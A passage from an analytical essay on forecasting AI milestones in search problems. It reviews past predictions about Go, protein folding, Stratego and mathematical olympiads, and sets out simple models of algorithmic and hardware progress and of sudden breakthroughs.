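People did well when they forecast nearer milestones. In 1997 Darren Cook, a software developer, asked Go programmers and others when a program would reach 1 dan. John Tromp, who later counted the legal Go positions, thought the answers too optimistic and offered to bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. Cook accepted, and Tromp won the bet in London in December 2010 by beating The Many Faces of Go 4–0. In January 2012 he lost 3–1 to Zen, another program.

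Tromp set his deadline 13 years ahead, and a program first beat him only about a year after it passed. He had improved from 1 kyu when he made the bet to 2 dan when he played the match, which made him harder to beat. His forecast was also a lower bound, which is easier to get right than a date, since an earlier deadline such as 2005 would have been just as correct.

Players on a Go forum voted on both matches. In *The Shodan Go Bet* (2010), 61% of 36 voters picked Tromp in a poll that closed the day before play began. In *Rerun of the Tromp-Taylor bet*, about the 2012 match, 24 of 39 voters picked Zen, and the most common answer was 3–1, the exact score. Some voters in the second poll may have voted after the games had started. Voters could look up each side's rank, which removes most of the difficulty of forecasting the winner.

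Brundage made a forecast of this short-range kind on the eve of the Lee match. He plotted AlphaGo's published ratings at two seconds per move against the amount of hardware, and extrapolated the trend to the equivalent of five minutes per move. This gave a rating of about 3,500, roughly Lee's level. He also expected that AlphaGo's developers had improved the program, and gave it "a very good chance" of winning. He was more confident in AlphaGo than the users of the two forecasting sites were, and AlphaGo won.

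### Hsu's brute-force plan

Hsu had helped build Deep Blue, and in *Cracking Go* (2007), an article for the magazine IEEE Spectrum, he argued that the same approach would work for Go. Leading Go programmers dismissed brute force, he wrote, just as chess experts had 40 years earlier. In chess, searching one move deeper had added 200 to 300 rating points, and faster hardware had bought the extra depth. (By "brute force" Hsu means trying every move for a fixed number of turns, with pruning, rather than playing out the whole game.)

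Hsu's plan had to deal with two problems, and the size of the tree was the easier one. With about 200 choices per turn, each extra turn multiplies the search by 200, or by about 14 with perfect alpha-beta pruning. Hsu added null-move pruning, in which the program passes during its search, so that the opponent moves twice in a row, and then searches to a shallower depth than usual. If the program's position is still good, it would almost certainly be good without the pass, so the program can stop examining that branch. Together, the two kinds of pruning appear to reduce the factor to about the fourth root of the number of choices, or 3.8 in Go. Deep Blue, which didn't use null-move pruning, faced a factor of about 6 in chess. Hsu concluded that a machine no faster than Deep Blue could look 12 turns ahead in Go.

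Scoring the positions at the end of the search was the harder problem. Hsu estimated that determining whether one group of stones would survive could require searching 1,000 to a million positions. A board may have more than ten such groups. If ten of them all affect one another, the numbers multiply, and the worst case is a million to the tenth power, or 10⁶⁰ positions.

Hsu's answer was to store results and reuse them. Most fights in Go take place in one part of the board, so the program could record which points a result depends on and look the result up again for as long as nobody has played there. He thought it "conceivable" that scoring a position would then cost no more than settling a single group, at most a million positions. A machine a million times faster than Deep Blue could afford that. He found the million in three steps:

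1. A modern chip could be more than 100 times as fast as the whole of Deep Blue.
2. Running 480 of those chips together would give at least another factor of 100.
3. Ten years of Moore's law would give a further 100.

That makes more than 100 trillion positions a second, and his gut feeling was that a hundredth of this would be enough.

A machine that plays at world-champion level appeared about a year and a half before Hsu's ten years were up. But AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, which Hsu had expected to play no significant part, and it scored positions with a learned network. AlphaGo Zero could examine perhaps 30 million positions in a whole match game, while Hsu's machine would have examined three million times as many every second. The blog post *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?*, a reply to Hsu at the time, forecast the method better, saying that the most promising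 direction was "obviously" Monte Carlo.

Hsu predicted the date better than almost anyone, and did so more than eight years ahead. But he also forecast that such a machine could be built by brute force, which nobody has proved or disproved because no one has built one. The weak point in his forecast is the scoring step, where estimates of the computation required vary by a factor of 1,000 even if the fights stay separate.

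Hsu's forecast got the date right but the method wrong, so it is weaker evidence of skill than the date alone suggests. If he had made ten forecasts by similar reasoning, the ones where no other method succeeded in time would probably have failed. One general idea in his article did hold up, that people should look for alternatives when the obvious method is estimated to need a huge amount of computation.

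"Within ten years" is also easier to get right than a single year. If every year in the window is equally likely, Hsu's forecast gives each year a 10% chance, and Bowling's gives each year 20%. Bowling was more precise, but he made his forecast only about a year before the event and had more evidence. In December 2014, Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey had reported a neural network that beat GNU Go, a conventional search program, in 86% of games without doing any search. Neural networks looked set to "thrash" the best human players, according to an MIT Technology Review headline from that month listed on the Chessprogramming wiki. Coulom and Bostrom had made their forecasts before Clark and Storkey's result.

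### Did AlphaGo arrive ten years early?

The claim that a program beat a Go professional sooner than experts had predicted comes partly from AlphaGo's developers. David Silver and Demis Hassabis wrote in *AlphaGo* (2016), Google's announcement of the win over Fan Hui, that experts had predicted it would be "at least another 10 years" before a program could beat an elite professional. They did not name the experts in that sentence.

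Coulom's remark shows how such a claim can grow as it is repeated. He reluctantly guessed "maybe ten years" in answer to a reporter's question. Big Think, summarizing the Wired article, wrote that "experts predict" computer dominance is at least ten years away. The Wired reporter did add, in his own voice, that ten years might be too optimistic. Google may have had other experts in mind, but there was no systematic survey for it to cite.

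Brundage makes this his main objection. He knew of no rigorous attempt to ask experts about Go, and several people, including Bowling and Brundage himself, disagreed with Coulom. He also argues that neural networks in other teams' programs had already sped up progress before the announcement. He thinks AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of schedule.

Brundage's objection casts more doubt on the word "experts" than on the surprise itself. Coulom had introduced Monte Carlo tree search and written one of the two best programs, so his judgement deserved weight if any single person's did. Levy and much of the 2012 audience also expected a longer wait. Brundage's own evidence is about as unsystematic as the evidence he criticises, and he admits that AlphaGo did surprise some experts.

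Other programs are a better test than opinions because they show roughly where the field would have been without AlphaGo. The list of games at computer-go.info shows that in March 2016, the month of the Lee match, Zen still needed three stones to beat a 9-dan professional. By the formula above, Zen was at 6.5 dan, 2.5 stones short of that level. It would have caught up in late 2018 at the old rate of one stone a year, or in 2021 at half a stone a year, roughly the pace since 2012. AlphaGo was therefore roughly two and a half to five years ahead of its rivals, which is less than a decade but still a big lead in a field where one team usually led by months.

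The size of the errors also depends on which event the forecasts are measured against. AlphaGo beat a professional in October 2015, Lee in March 2016, and Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in May 2017. Grace dates superhuman play to 2017 because AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind revealed that October, heavily beat the version that had played Ke, and so was very probably stronger than Ke too. Moving the target by 19 months doesn't change the verdict on Hut or Levy, but it changes Yamashita's error from almost nothing to two years. Coulom was talking about any win without a handicap, the earliest of the three events, so his error is slightly larger than the table at the start suggests.

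Sources disagree about what a Go program had to do to win the Ing Foundation's prize of more than $1 million. The New York Times reported in 1997 that it had to beat a human champion, and called winning the prize perhaps "an impossible dream". According to computer-go.info, it only had to beat trainee professionals without a handicap. That task was easier by about three stones, or three years of progress at the usual rate. Nobody won the prize before the sponsorship ended.

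Most of the forecasters did not account for an increase in the effort put into Go. Levy said he was wrong because he had not expected Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, to take up the game. The trend lines also left out such an increase, since they came mostly from programs by one or two people. It could have been foreseen. Brundage reports that at a meeting of game-AI specialists about a year before, the general view was that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress in Go. Hsu's ten-year forecast assumed such an effort from the beginning, in the form of a full-scale project with its own purpose-built hardware.

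## Did forecasts about later search problems do better?

Nearly everyone who got the date for Go wrong guessed too late. Four other cases help show whether that was specific to Go: predicting protein shapes, playing Stratego, proving mathematical results, and learning Go from no more games than a person plays.

### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and most proteins work only once the chain has folded into a particular shape. In *How to Fold Graciously* (1969), Cyrus Levinthal estimated that a chain of 150 amino acids could take about 10³⁰⁰ shapes. Real proteins fold within seconds, so Levinthal argued that they cannot be trying the shapes one by one. Shannon had similarly used 10¹²⁰ to argue that chess programs should not rely on brute force.

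In December 1999 IBM announced a five-year, $100 million plan to build a supercomputer called Blue Gene and use it to simulate folding. A simulation doesn't try out shapes either. It calculates the forces on every atom, moves each atom a tiny distance, and repeats. In *Blue Gene: A Vision for Protein Science Using a Petaflop Supercomputer* (2001), IBM's researchers estimated the work for 100 microseconds of folding:

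1. Each step covers 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, so 100 microseconds takes 10¹¹ steps.
2. Each step involves about 10⁹ forces between atoms, at about 1,000 operations each, or 10¹² operations.
3. The total is 10²³ operations, or about three years at the planned speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second.

Levinthal's count of shapes and the amount of computation needed for a simulation therefore differed by a factor of 10²⁷⁷ for much the same problem. Anyone who used Levinthal's number to estimate the computation required would have wrongly thought IBM's plan absurd.

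It was too optimistic about dates, though. In late 2004, when the five years were up, Blue Gene became the world's fastest supercomputer, but it ran at less than a tenth of the planned speed. In 2011 a different group reported simulating the folding of 12 proteins on a machine built only for such simulations. All 12 were small, with at most 80 amino acids, and folded quickly.

By then many biologists cared more about the narrower question of what shape a given chain ends up in. Every two years the organisers of a contest called CASP give competitors the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. They score each prediction from 0 to 100, and informally treat 90 as about as good as a laboratory measurement. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4.

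AlphaFold 2 was trained on well over 100,000 known structures and on the sequences of related proteins. Related sequences are informative because amino acids that touch in the folded shape tend to change together over evolution. According to *Highly Accurate Protein Structure Prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper and colleagues, 2021), the main training took about 11 days on 128 processor cores. Even at the chips' top speed, that is under 10²² FLOP, less than a tenth of what IBM expected to use to simulate one protein.

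AlphaFold can predict the final shape of most single proteins, but not how the chain folds into that shape or how fast, which is what Blue Gene was meant to study. So AlphaFold neither confirms nor refutes IBM's forecast, although the two often appear in the same story. IBM's plan is the closest thing to a dated forecast in this case, and it erred in the opposite direction from most forecasts about Go.

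### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of various ranks, then tries to capture the other side's flag. Players learn the rank of an enemy piece only when it fights one of theirs. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) puts the game tree at about 10⁵³⁵, compared with 10³⁶⁰ for Go.

Stratego's hidden ranks are a worse problem than the size of its game tree. In Texas hold'em poker, an opponent can hold one of 1,326 hands, and the best poker programs reason about all of them. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, count more than 10³³ ways to arrange one side's pieces in Stratego, so methods whose computation grows with the number of hidden possibilities are infeasible. A move also has no fixed value, because players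 can bluff. For example, advancing an unknown piece toward the enemy is threatening only if the player sometimes does it with a strong piece.

DeepMind's Stratego program DeepNash, which Perolat and colleagues described in 2022, did almost no search during play. It won 84% of 50 games against strong players on a Stratego website and reached third place in the site's rankings. Sokota and colleagues say the effort took dozens of researchers and millions of dollars of computation, and that the best humans were still better.

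Their own program, Ataraxos, played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. It won 15, lost one and drew four. With draws counted as half a win, it scored 85%, close to DeepNash's 84% but against a much stronger opponent. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and he knew the program would not adapt to him.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Training cost | Millions of dollars | A few thousand dollars |
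| Self-play games | About 5 billion | 163 million |
| Result | 84% against strong players on a website | 85% against a four-time world champion |

Ataraxos owes most of its success to two ideas, the first of which concerns training. When two copies of a program learn from each other in a game with hidden information, they can keep cycling through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, where if one plays more rock, the other shifts to paper, and then the first shifts to scissors. Ataraxos reduces this cycling by pulling its play towards randomness, strongly at first and then gradually less, and by making smaller adjustments as the pull weakens.

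The second idea is a way to search without listing 10³³ arrangements. Before each move, the program does the following:

1. A "belief network", which has learned from self-play what hidden pieces tend to be, produces a sample of plausible arrangements.
2. For each candidate move, the program plays on from those arrangements, up to 40 turns ahead, and averages the network's estimates of who is winning.
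3. It shifts its move probabilities a little towards the moves that did well, and picks a move at random from the new probabilities.

This took about 1.26 seconds per move.

Sokota and colleagues estimate that training the program cost about a 500th as much as training DeepNash. Part of that saving must come from newer chips and a very fast simulator. But the program also needed only a 30th as many games and a 100th as many training examples, which faster chips can't explain. The training ran for a week on 16 graphics processors, plus four days on four of them for the belief network. If the processors ran at top speed, that comes to roughly 10²² FLOP, less than a twentieth of what AlphaGo Zero's longer run took, even though Stratego has a larger game tree than Go.

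Nobody seems to have published a dated forecast for Stratego, so there is no forecast error to measure. However, according to Sokota and colleagues, people expected search with this much hidden information to be such a serious technical challenge that DeepNash's developers effectively did without it. Three years later, a small academic group got such search to work with a fairly simple method.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports similar success at an online strategy game that, like Stratego, hides information from the players. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the program beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. Like Ataraxos, it saved computation by learning only from the moves that had made the most difference.

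### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

A proof is a string of symbols. A page holds about 2,000 characters, so with 100 symbols to choose from, there are about 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible one-page strings. This number is useless for forecasting because it is the same for a one-page proof that a student could find as for one that nobody has found.

Unlike Stratego, mathematics has a set of forecasts with probabilities attached. Several concern the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. In late 2021, while arguing about whether AI progress would be smooth or abrupt, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky each gave a probability that an AI would reach a gold-medal score by 2025. Christiano recorded both in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts and superforecasters answered a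 similar question. The organisers reported the answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Forecaster | Year | Probability of gold by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 2021 | At least 16% |
| Experts on AI | 2022 | 8.6% |
| Christiano | 2021 | 8% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% |

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a system had scored 35 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the minimum for a gold medal. Both systems solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limits and wrote their answers in ordinary language. The contest's markers graded Google DeepMind's answers, and former medallists graded OpenAI's.

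All the forecasters in the table thought this unlikely, but one event is weak evidence of which of them is best. Yudkowsky's figure was twice Christiano's, so the result should double anyone's odds on Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's. It should raise the odds on Yudkowsky's view over the superforecasters' about sevenfold. Neither change is decisive, since events that a forecaster gives an 8% chance should still happen about one time in 12.

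Three other questions in the tournament about AI tests have also resolved, which gives a little more evidence. They covered competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading long passages, and language models did better than expected on all three. Across the four questions, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. The same improvement in language models raised all four scores, so the forecasters' errors are closer to one large mistake than to four independent ones.

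Forecasts made nearer the time were better, as they were for Go. In 2024, two DeepMind systems together scored 28 points at the IMO, one short of gold, although they took far longer than the contest allows on some problems. The median forecast of 15 people on Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* was November 2025. The two systems that won gold were not publicly available, so they were not what that question asked about.

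### FrontierMath and unsolved problems

The research institute Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a collection of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Its hardest part, Tier 4, is meant to resemble research. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, or two or three of its 50 problems. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, then solved the one problem that no AI had solved.

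The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 to 43 problems, according to its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A model can't reliably get credit for a problem whose official answer is wrong, so the first score may have been slightly too low. This can explain only a small part of the rise from 5% to 97.6%.

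The longest-range forecasts are about problems that no human has solved. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked researchers in autumn 2023 when an AI could solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 27 years, or by about 2050. Experts surveyed in 2025 were more optimistic but disagreed widely. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of them put the chance of an AI solving a Millennium problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

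New results may already count against those forecasts. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The same model was behind OpenAI's claim a month earlier about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the Millennium problems. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI says the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Mathematicians will need time to go through them, so it is too early to score the 2050 forecast.

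### Why nobody can credit algorithms alone

Developers have not published how much computation they used to train the mathematics systems, so it is unclear whether mathematics is a second case, after Go, of better algorithms making a hopeless search feasible.

A test score shows at most how much effective compute a system has, not how that divides between physical computation and algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a new model does as well on a test as the old one would have done with 40 times as much training compute. Its developer may have used ten times as much computation and methods four times as efficient, or four times as much computation and methods ten times as efficient. Finding out which requires knowing how much computation the developer used.

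The computation spent on each problem is a third factor. A system that writes thousands of attempts and chooses among them may beat a better-trained one that writes a single answer, and the developers of the two IMO systems did not disclose how much computation theirs used per problem either. Sokota and colleagues did publish their hardware, running times and number of games, so others can at least begin to estimate what each factor contributed to Ataraxos's results.

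One partial way to separate the effect of a procedure from the effect of training is to change only how existing models are used. Huang and Yang did this with three models in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*. Their procedure has a model write a solution, look for errors in it, and correct them, in repeated rounds. According to the title, this is enough for gold on the 2025 problems. Since the models were already trained, none of the improvement can come from extra training compute. But the extra rounds use inference compute, and the experiment doesn't show that the procedure needs only a small amount.

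Algorithms may still have contributed a lot. The estimates for language models given earlier suggest that training became several times more efficient each year, and a gain of that size would matter a great deal for Olympiad problems too. But those estimates are averages over many models and tasks, so applying one to Olympiad problems would be a guess.

### Go on a human's ration of games

AlphaGo's success left open the harder problem of whether a program could reach top professional strength after playing only as many games as a person needs to get there. A computer can play that many games in minutes.

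For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016, just after AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. They asked when a program would be able to "defeat the best Go players, training only on as many games" as those players have played. For reference, they told respondents that Lee had probably played 50,000 games in his life and AlphaGo perhaps a hundred million. Later surveys have repeated the question.

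| Survey | Date with even odds | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Mid-2024 | 8 |
| 2022 | 2032 | 10 |
| 2023 | 2033 or earlier | 10 or fewer |

The first two dates are medians that the writer Scott Alexander took from the responses (*Through a Glass Darkly*). The 2023 paper combines answers differently and lists the tasks it puts more than ten years away. The last row reflects Go's absence from that list. People who answered in 2023 chose dates about a year and a half earlier than those chosen the year before, but chance could easily produce a difference that large.

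Over six years, the expected date moved seven and a half years later, so the expected wait grew by about a year and a half. The wording can't be the reason, because AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) kept almost all the questions the same. However, most respondents were new, and in 2016 each milestone went to a random subset of that year's respondents, sometimes as few as 24.

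The 2016 date has passed, and no published program appears to have met the target. Even the programs that needed the fewest games are still far from it. KataGo's original run took about 960 million turns. At 200 turns a game, that is almost five million games, nearly 100 times Lee's total. Facebook AI (2019) reports 20 million games for the final version of ELF OpenGo, or 400 times Lee's total.

Even so, the forecast may not have been wrong. Survey respondents predict when a task will become "feasible", which the 2023 version defines as when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Perhaps a laboratory could do this task but none has chosen to. Self-play games require only computation, so laboratories have little reason to use fewer games unless that also reduces computation.

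The question also counts games without considering how much search goes into each move. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations before every move in training. A program could run a thousand times as many per move and play far fewer games, and whether this would count as learning from human-like experience is a matter of judgment. The comparison is also unfair to programs because, as Facebook AI points out, ELF OpenGo had no stronger player to tell it which of its moves were bad, whereas professionals grow up with teachers.

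### Which way did the errors run?

Most of the forecasts about mathematics were too late, while the ones about human-like Go and IBM's supercomputer were too early, if they were wrong. Larger sets of forecasts also had mixed results.

The 2016 survey asked about 32 milestones. Alexander graded the answers in 2023 and found six dates too early and six too late. Levermore (2023) judged that the researchers had expected nine milestones by early 2023 and that ten had happened. He also tested whether making all the forecasts later or earlier would have improved their Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the milestone happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. The actual forecasts scored 0.21. Multiplying every waiting time by 1.5 raised the score to 0.26, and dividing by 1.5 raised it to 0.29. Levermore calls 0.21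 fairly good, though answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25.

The researchers who answered in 2022 did much worse. Alexander counted nine milestones that came earlier than their median date and none that came later. Some had happened before the survey. For example, a program beat leading professionals at poker in 2019, but the median answer for poker was 2027. Alexander's judges considered five others met by ChatGPT about three months after the survey closed, which respondents had expected to take four to ten years.

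The count is lopsided partly because of when he made it. Every median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 or later, so in 2023 the only errors he could find were events that came earlier than forecast. The same caution applies to any long-range forecast graded before its date arrives, including the mathematics forecasts that look worst today, such as 2050 for a famous open problem. But timing doesn't fully explain the result, because respondents had given eight of the nine events less than a 10% chance of happening so early.

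The tournament's forecasters were far too optimistic about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not too cautious about technology in general. For 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across the 38 questions resolved so far, individual forecasters were no more accurate overall than either a simple rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend.

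Forecasts of AI's recent progress in language and mathematics tended to predict it too late, but forecasts in other areas did not all err in that direction. Money may explain the difference. Large companies spent heavily on language models after 2020, and results came sooner than people had expected, just as Google's involvement had sped up progress in Go. Hardly anyone was funding programs that play the video game Angry Birds. Researchers in both 2016 and 2022 expected it to be among the first milestones AI would reach, but AI had still not reached it in 2023.

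If this is right, moving every forecast a few years earlier would not help much, because the milestones would stay in the same order. In the 2022 survey, Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which researchers expected AI to master the tasks and the order in which it did.

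## How can one estimate when a search problem will become tractable?

Past forecasts did not all err in one direction, so a forecaster has to estimate the date for each problem separately. If people know a method for a task but can't yet afford to run it, the date depends on three numbers. R is the computation the task needs divided by the computation someone will pay for. Better algorithms reduce the need by a factor a each year, while cheaper hardware and bigger budgets raise the affordable amount by a factor g. After t years the ratio has fallen to R/(ag)ᵗ. The crossover date, when it reaches 1, is

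t = log R / (log a + log g)

years away.

Suppose a task needs a million times more computation than is feasible, and g is 1.35, slightly below the 1.4 of Moore's law. If algorithms don't improve, a is 1 and the wait is 6/0.130, or about 46 years. If they become three times as efficient each year, which is close to the lower estimates for language models, the wait drops to about 10 years.

Those figures assume a constant budget. Other assumptions about spending give these waits, in years:

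| Spending | Hardware and spending only | With a = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 46 | 10 |
| Grows 20% a year | 29 | 9 |
| Doubles every year | 14 | 7 |
| Rises 1,000-fold at once, then stays constant | 23 | 5 |

Spending can't double every year for long, because a budget of $1 million would reach about $16 billion after 14 years. A single large jump is more plausible, and it happens when a rich company takes an interest in a problem that university groups had worked on.

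An error in a usually matters more than an error in R. A tenfold error in R moves the date by about eight years if only hardware improves, and by less than two years if a is 3. But for the median textbook problem with a thousand items, a is only 1.06, so closing a millionfold gap takes 39 years, compared with 10 if a is 3. A forecaster who uses a rate from language models for another kind of problem could easily be wrong by decades.

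Cryptographers estimate R routinely because they have to choose keys that are impractical to break. *Large-scale computations for PKC* (Thome, 2024) lists three ways to do it, all of which require a known method. One can extrapolate from completed computations using the formula for the best known method, simulate the method at the larger size, or improve the program and show that it scales.

### Why the trend model fails for Go

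Playing Go by brute force would take about 10³³⁴ years on a very fast machine. If someone will pay for one year on that machine, R is 10³³⁴, and the formula gives a wait of about 2,560 years with hardware progress alone, or about 550 years with a = 3. Perfect pruning lowers R to 10¹⁵⁴, which shortens these waits to about 1,180 and 250 years.

AlphaGo won long before any of those dates because its developers changed both the target and the method, which the trend model treats as fixed.

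The model works much better for Go once the method is known. Training a superhuman program with KataGo's methods would have taken the fastest supercomputer of 1997 about a century, so for a one-year budget R was about 100. The fastest supercomputers became 280 times faster over the next nine years, so g was about 1.87. The crossover would have come after seven years, in 2004, or a few years later if the machines ran well below full speed. Nobody could have made this calculation in 1997, because KataGo's methods did not exist yet.

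### Advances that arrive at random

The simplest way to allow for an unknown method is to suppose that a decisive advance arrives at a constant yearly rate, λ. The probability that one arrives within T years is then

1 − e^(−λT).

If λ is 0.05, the probability of success within ten years is about 39%. The average wait is 20 years, but there is an even chance of success within 14.

If λ is known and constant, past failure doesn't change the chance of success next year. In practice forecasters have to estimate λ, and past failure should lower their estimate. At a rate of 0.1 per year, a problem would have only a 5% chance of remaining intractable through 30 years of attempts, so lasting that long is evidence that the rate is lower. Those 30 years don't rule out a rate of 0.03, which would still give a 26% chance of success in the next decade.

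One can estimate λ from how often similar problems have been solved. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a set of conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the dates when mathematicians proposed and settled them. The estimate includes conjectures that are still open, counting each as unsolved up to the present. A constant rate fits the data closely, with half the conjectures still open after 117 years. That makes λ about 0.006 per year, or a 6% chance that an open conjecture is settled within ten years.

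Lists like this make λ look too high when people remember solved problems better than open ones. Suppose 1,000 problems each have a λ of 0.01 per year. After 50 years, people have solved about 393 and left 607 open. If everyone remembers all the solved problems but only a quarter of the open ones, the remembered list has 393 solved and 152 open. Estimating λ from that list gives −ln(152/545)/50, or about 0.026, roughly two and a half times the true rate. A list of only famous breakthroughs is even worse, because it has no open problems to use in calculating a rate.

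Bergal also notes that the estimated rate could be too low, because conjectures that were especially hard to settle may be more notable. It isn't clear whether this bias is larger than the opposite one, and settling a conjecture is at best a rough analogue of finding a faster algorithm.

Rates from the past may also be too low now that AI systems do mathematics. Scientific American reports that language models have helped people settle many of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Most of this help was better literature search, but in at least two cases a model produced an original, valid proof with little human input. *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026), a Russian news report, states that OpenAI and Anthropic almost simultaneously presented proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an important conjecture about how hard it is to compute with polynomials, in November 2026. These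 cases are a reason to raise λ for mathematical problems, but they are successes that people chose to report, so we can't use them to estimate how much to raise it.

### How often does progress jump?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures jumps in 38 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs. It expresses the size of a jump in years of progress at the old rate. Suppose a measure stands at 600 and has been growing by 2 a year, and five years later a new device reaches 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the device arrived 95 years early.

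The researchers found ten events that were clearly more than 100 years ahead of a trend. On average, a trend had such a jump about once in a thousand years, though these jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress. At that rate (λ = 0.001 per year), the chance of a jump in the next decade is about 1%. This is probably too high for an arbitrary trend, because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

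Neither of the two AI trends in the collection had a jump that put it ten years ahead of its past rate of progress. The largest jump in chess was a 2008 program four years ahead of the trend, and AlexNet was only a few years ahead in image recognition. A commenter on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* objects that chess is a biased choice because people study it for its long record of steady improvement. The commenter says that a single paper cut the computation needed for some other problems by 20 orders of magnitude.

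Go was not among the 38 trends, but the published ratings allow a rough check. At 230 points per rank, the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui was about five ranks stronger than Crazy Stone, the version that beat Lee was about three ranks stronger than that, and AlphaGo Zero was about six ranks stronger again. At the old pace of one rank a year, no single step is a ten-year jump, but together they amount to roughly 14 years of progress in about two. The true figure is probably smaller, since matches between related programs tend to exaggerate differences in strength.

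This pattern is common. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that the rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking, but it is a reason for forecasters to consider a higher value of a after a surprise, instead of assuming that the old rate will resume from a higher level.

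Progress also looks smoother when a measure combines more problems. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* describes improvement in algorithms as mostly incremental over a period of years, but it also notes that the steady gains in SAT competitions came from very uneven improvements on particular problems. A forecast about one problem should therefore allow for larger jumps than a chart of the whole field suggests.

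Whether something counts as a jump can depend on the curve one fits to earlier progress. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if one expects ship sizes to grow exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if one fits the accelerating curve that warships had been following. A commenter on *observed patterns around major technological advancements* complains more broadly that people choose the measure and the period to suit the story they want to tell. The best protection is to choose both before looking at what happened.

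### The case against forecasting breakthroughs

Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge, because anyone who knew today what people will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. If he is right, nobody can know the value of λ for an unknown method, even if they can write down a number for it.

High-temperature superconductors support Popper's side. A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance, but only when cold enough. Physicists thought a 1957 theory ruled out superconductors above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found one near that limit in an unexpected class of materials, and a year later they had one that worked above 90 kelvin. A trend line would have missed this jump, and asking experts about the theory would have made the forecast worse.

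Grace thinks that someone following the development of rockets could plausibly have predicted the jump in speed that came with intercontinental missiles. These missiles cut the time needed to send a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. The gain in speed across the Atlantic was equal to about 500 years of progress at the earlier rate. Rockets had been improving faster than aircraft for some time, but this didn't affect the speed record for crossing the ocean until they had the range to cross it. A missile that flies that far unpowered must travel at thousands of miles an hour, so the first one to cross was bound to break the record by a huge margin.

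A forecaster can estimate how often advances happen without knowing what they will be, as an insurer estimates the number of fires without knowing which houses will burn. Popper's argument counts against describing a future method, so it doesn't rule out this kind of estimate. The estimate depends on choosing similar cases well, and a problem unlike any other may have no similar cases to choose. In that case, a very low probability needs stronger support than "nobody knows how to do it", since nobody knew how to write a top-level Go program in 1997 and programs later beat the best players.

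### Signs that a crossover is near

Forecasters also look for signs in the problem itself. Six seem plausible, but each has appeared in some problems that later became tractable and in others that have not.

The most obvious sign that a search problem will become tractable is success on a small instance. In August 2009 Fuego beat a top professional at 9-by-9 Go, six and a half years before AlphaGo beat Lee on the full board. Researchers have also solved small boards exactly, but those results are a misleading sign for the full board. From 4-by-4 to 5-by-5 and then to 5-by-6, each extra point on the board multiplied the work by about two or three. Even at the lower rate, solving the full board would require searching more than 10¹⁰⁰ positions. One small success is therefore weak evidence unless results at other sizes show how fast the work grows.

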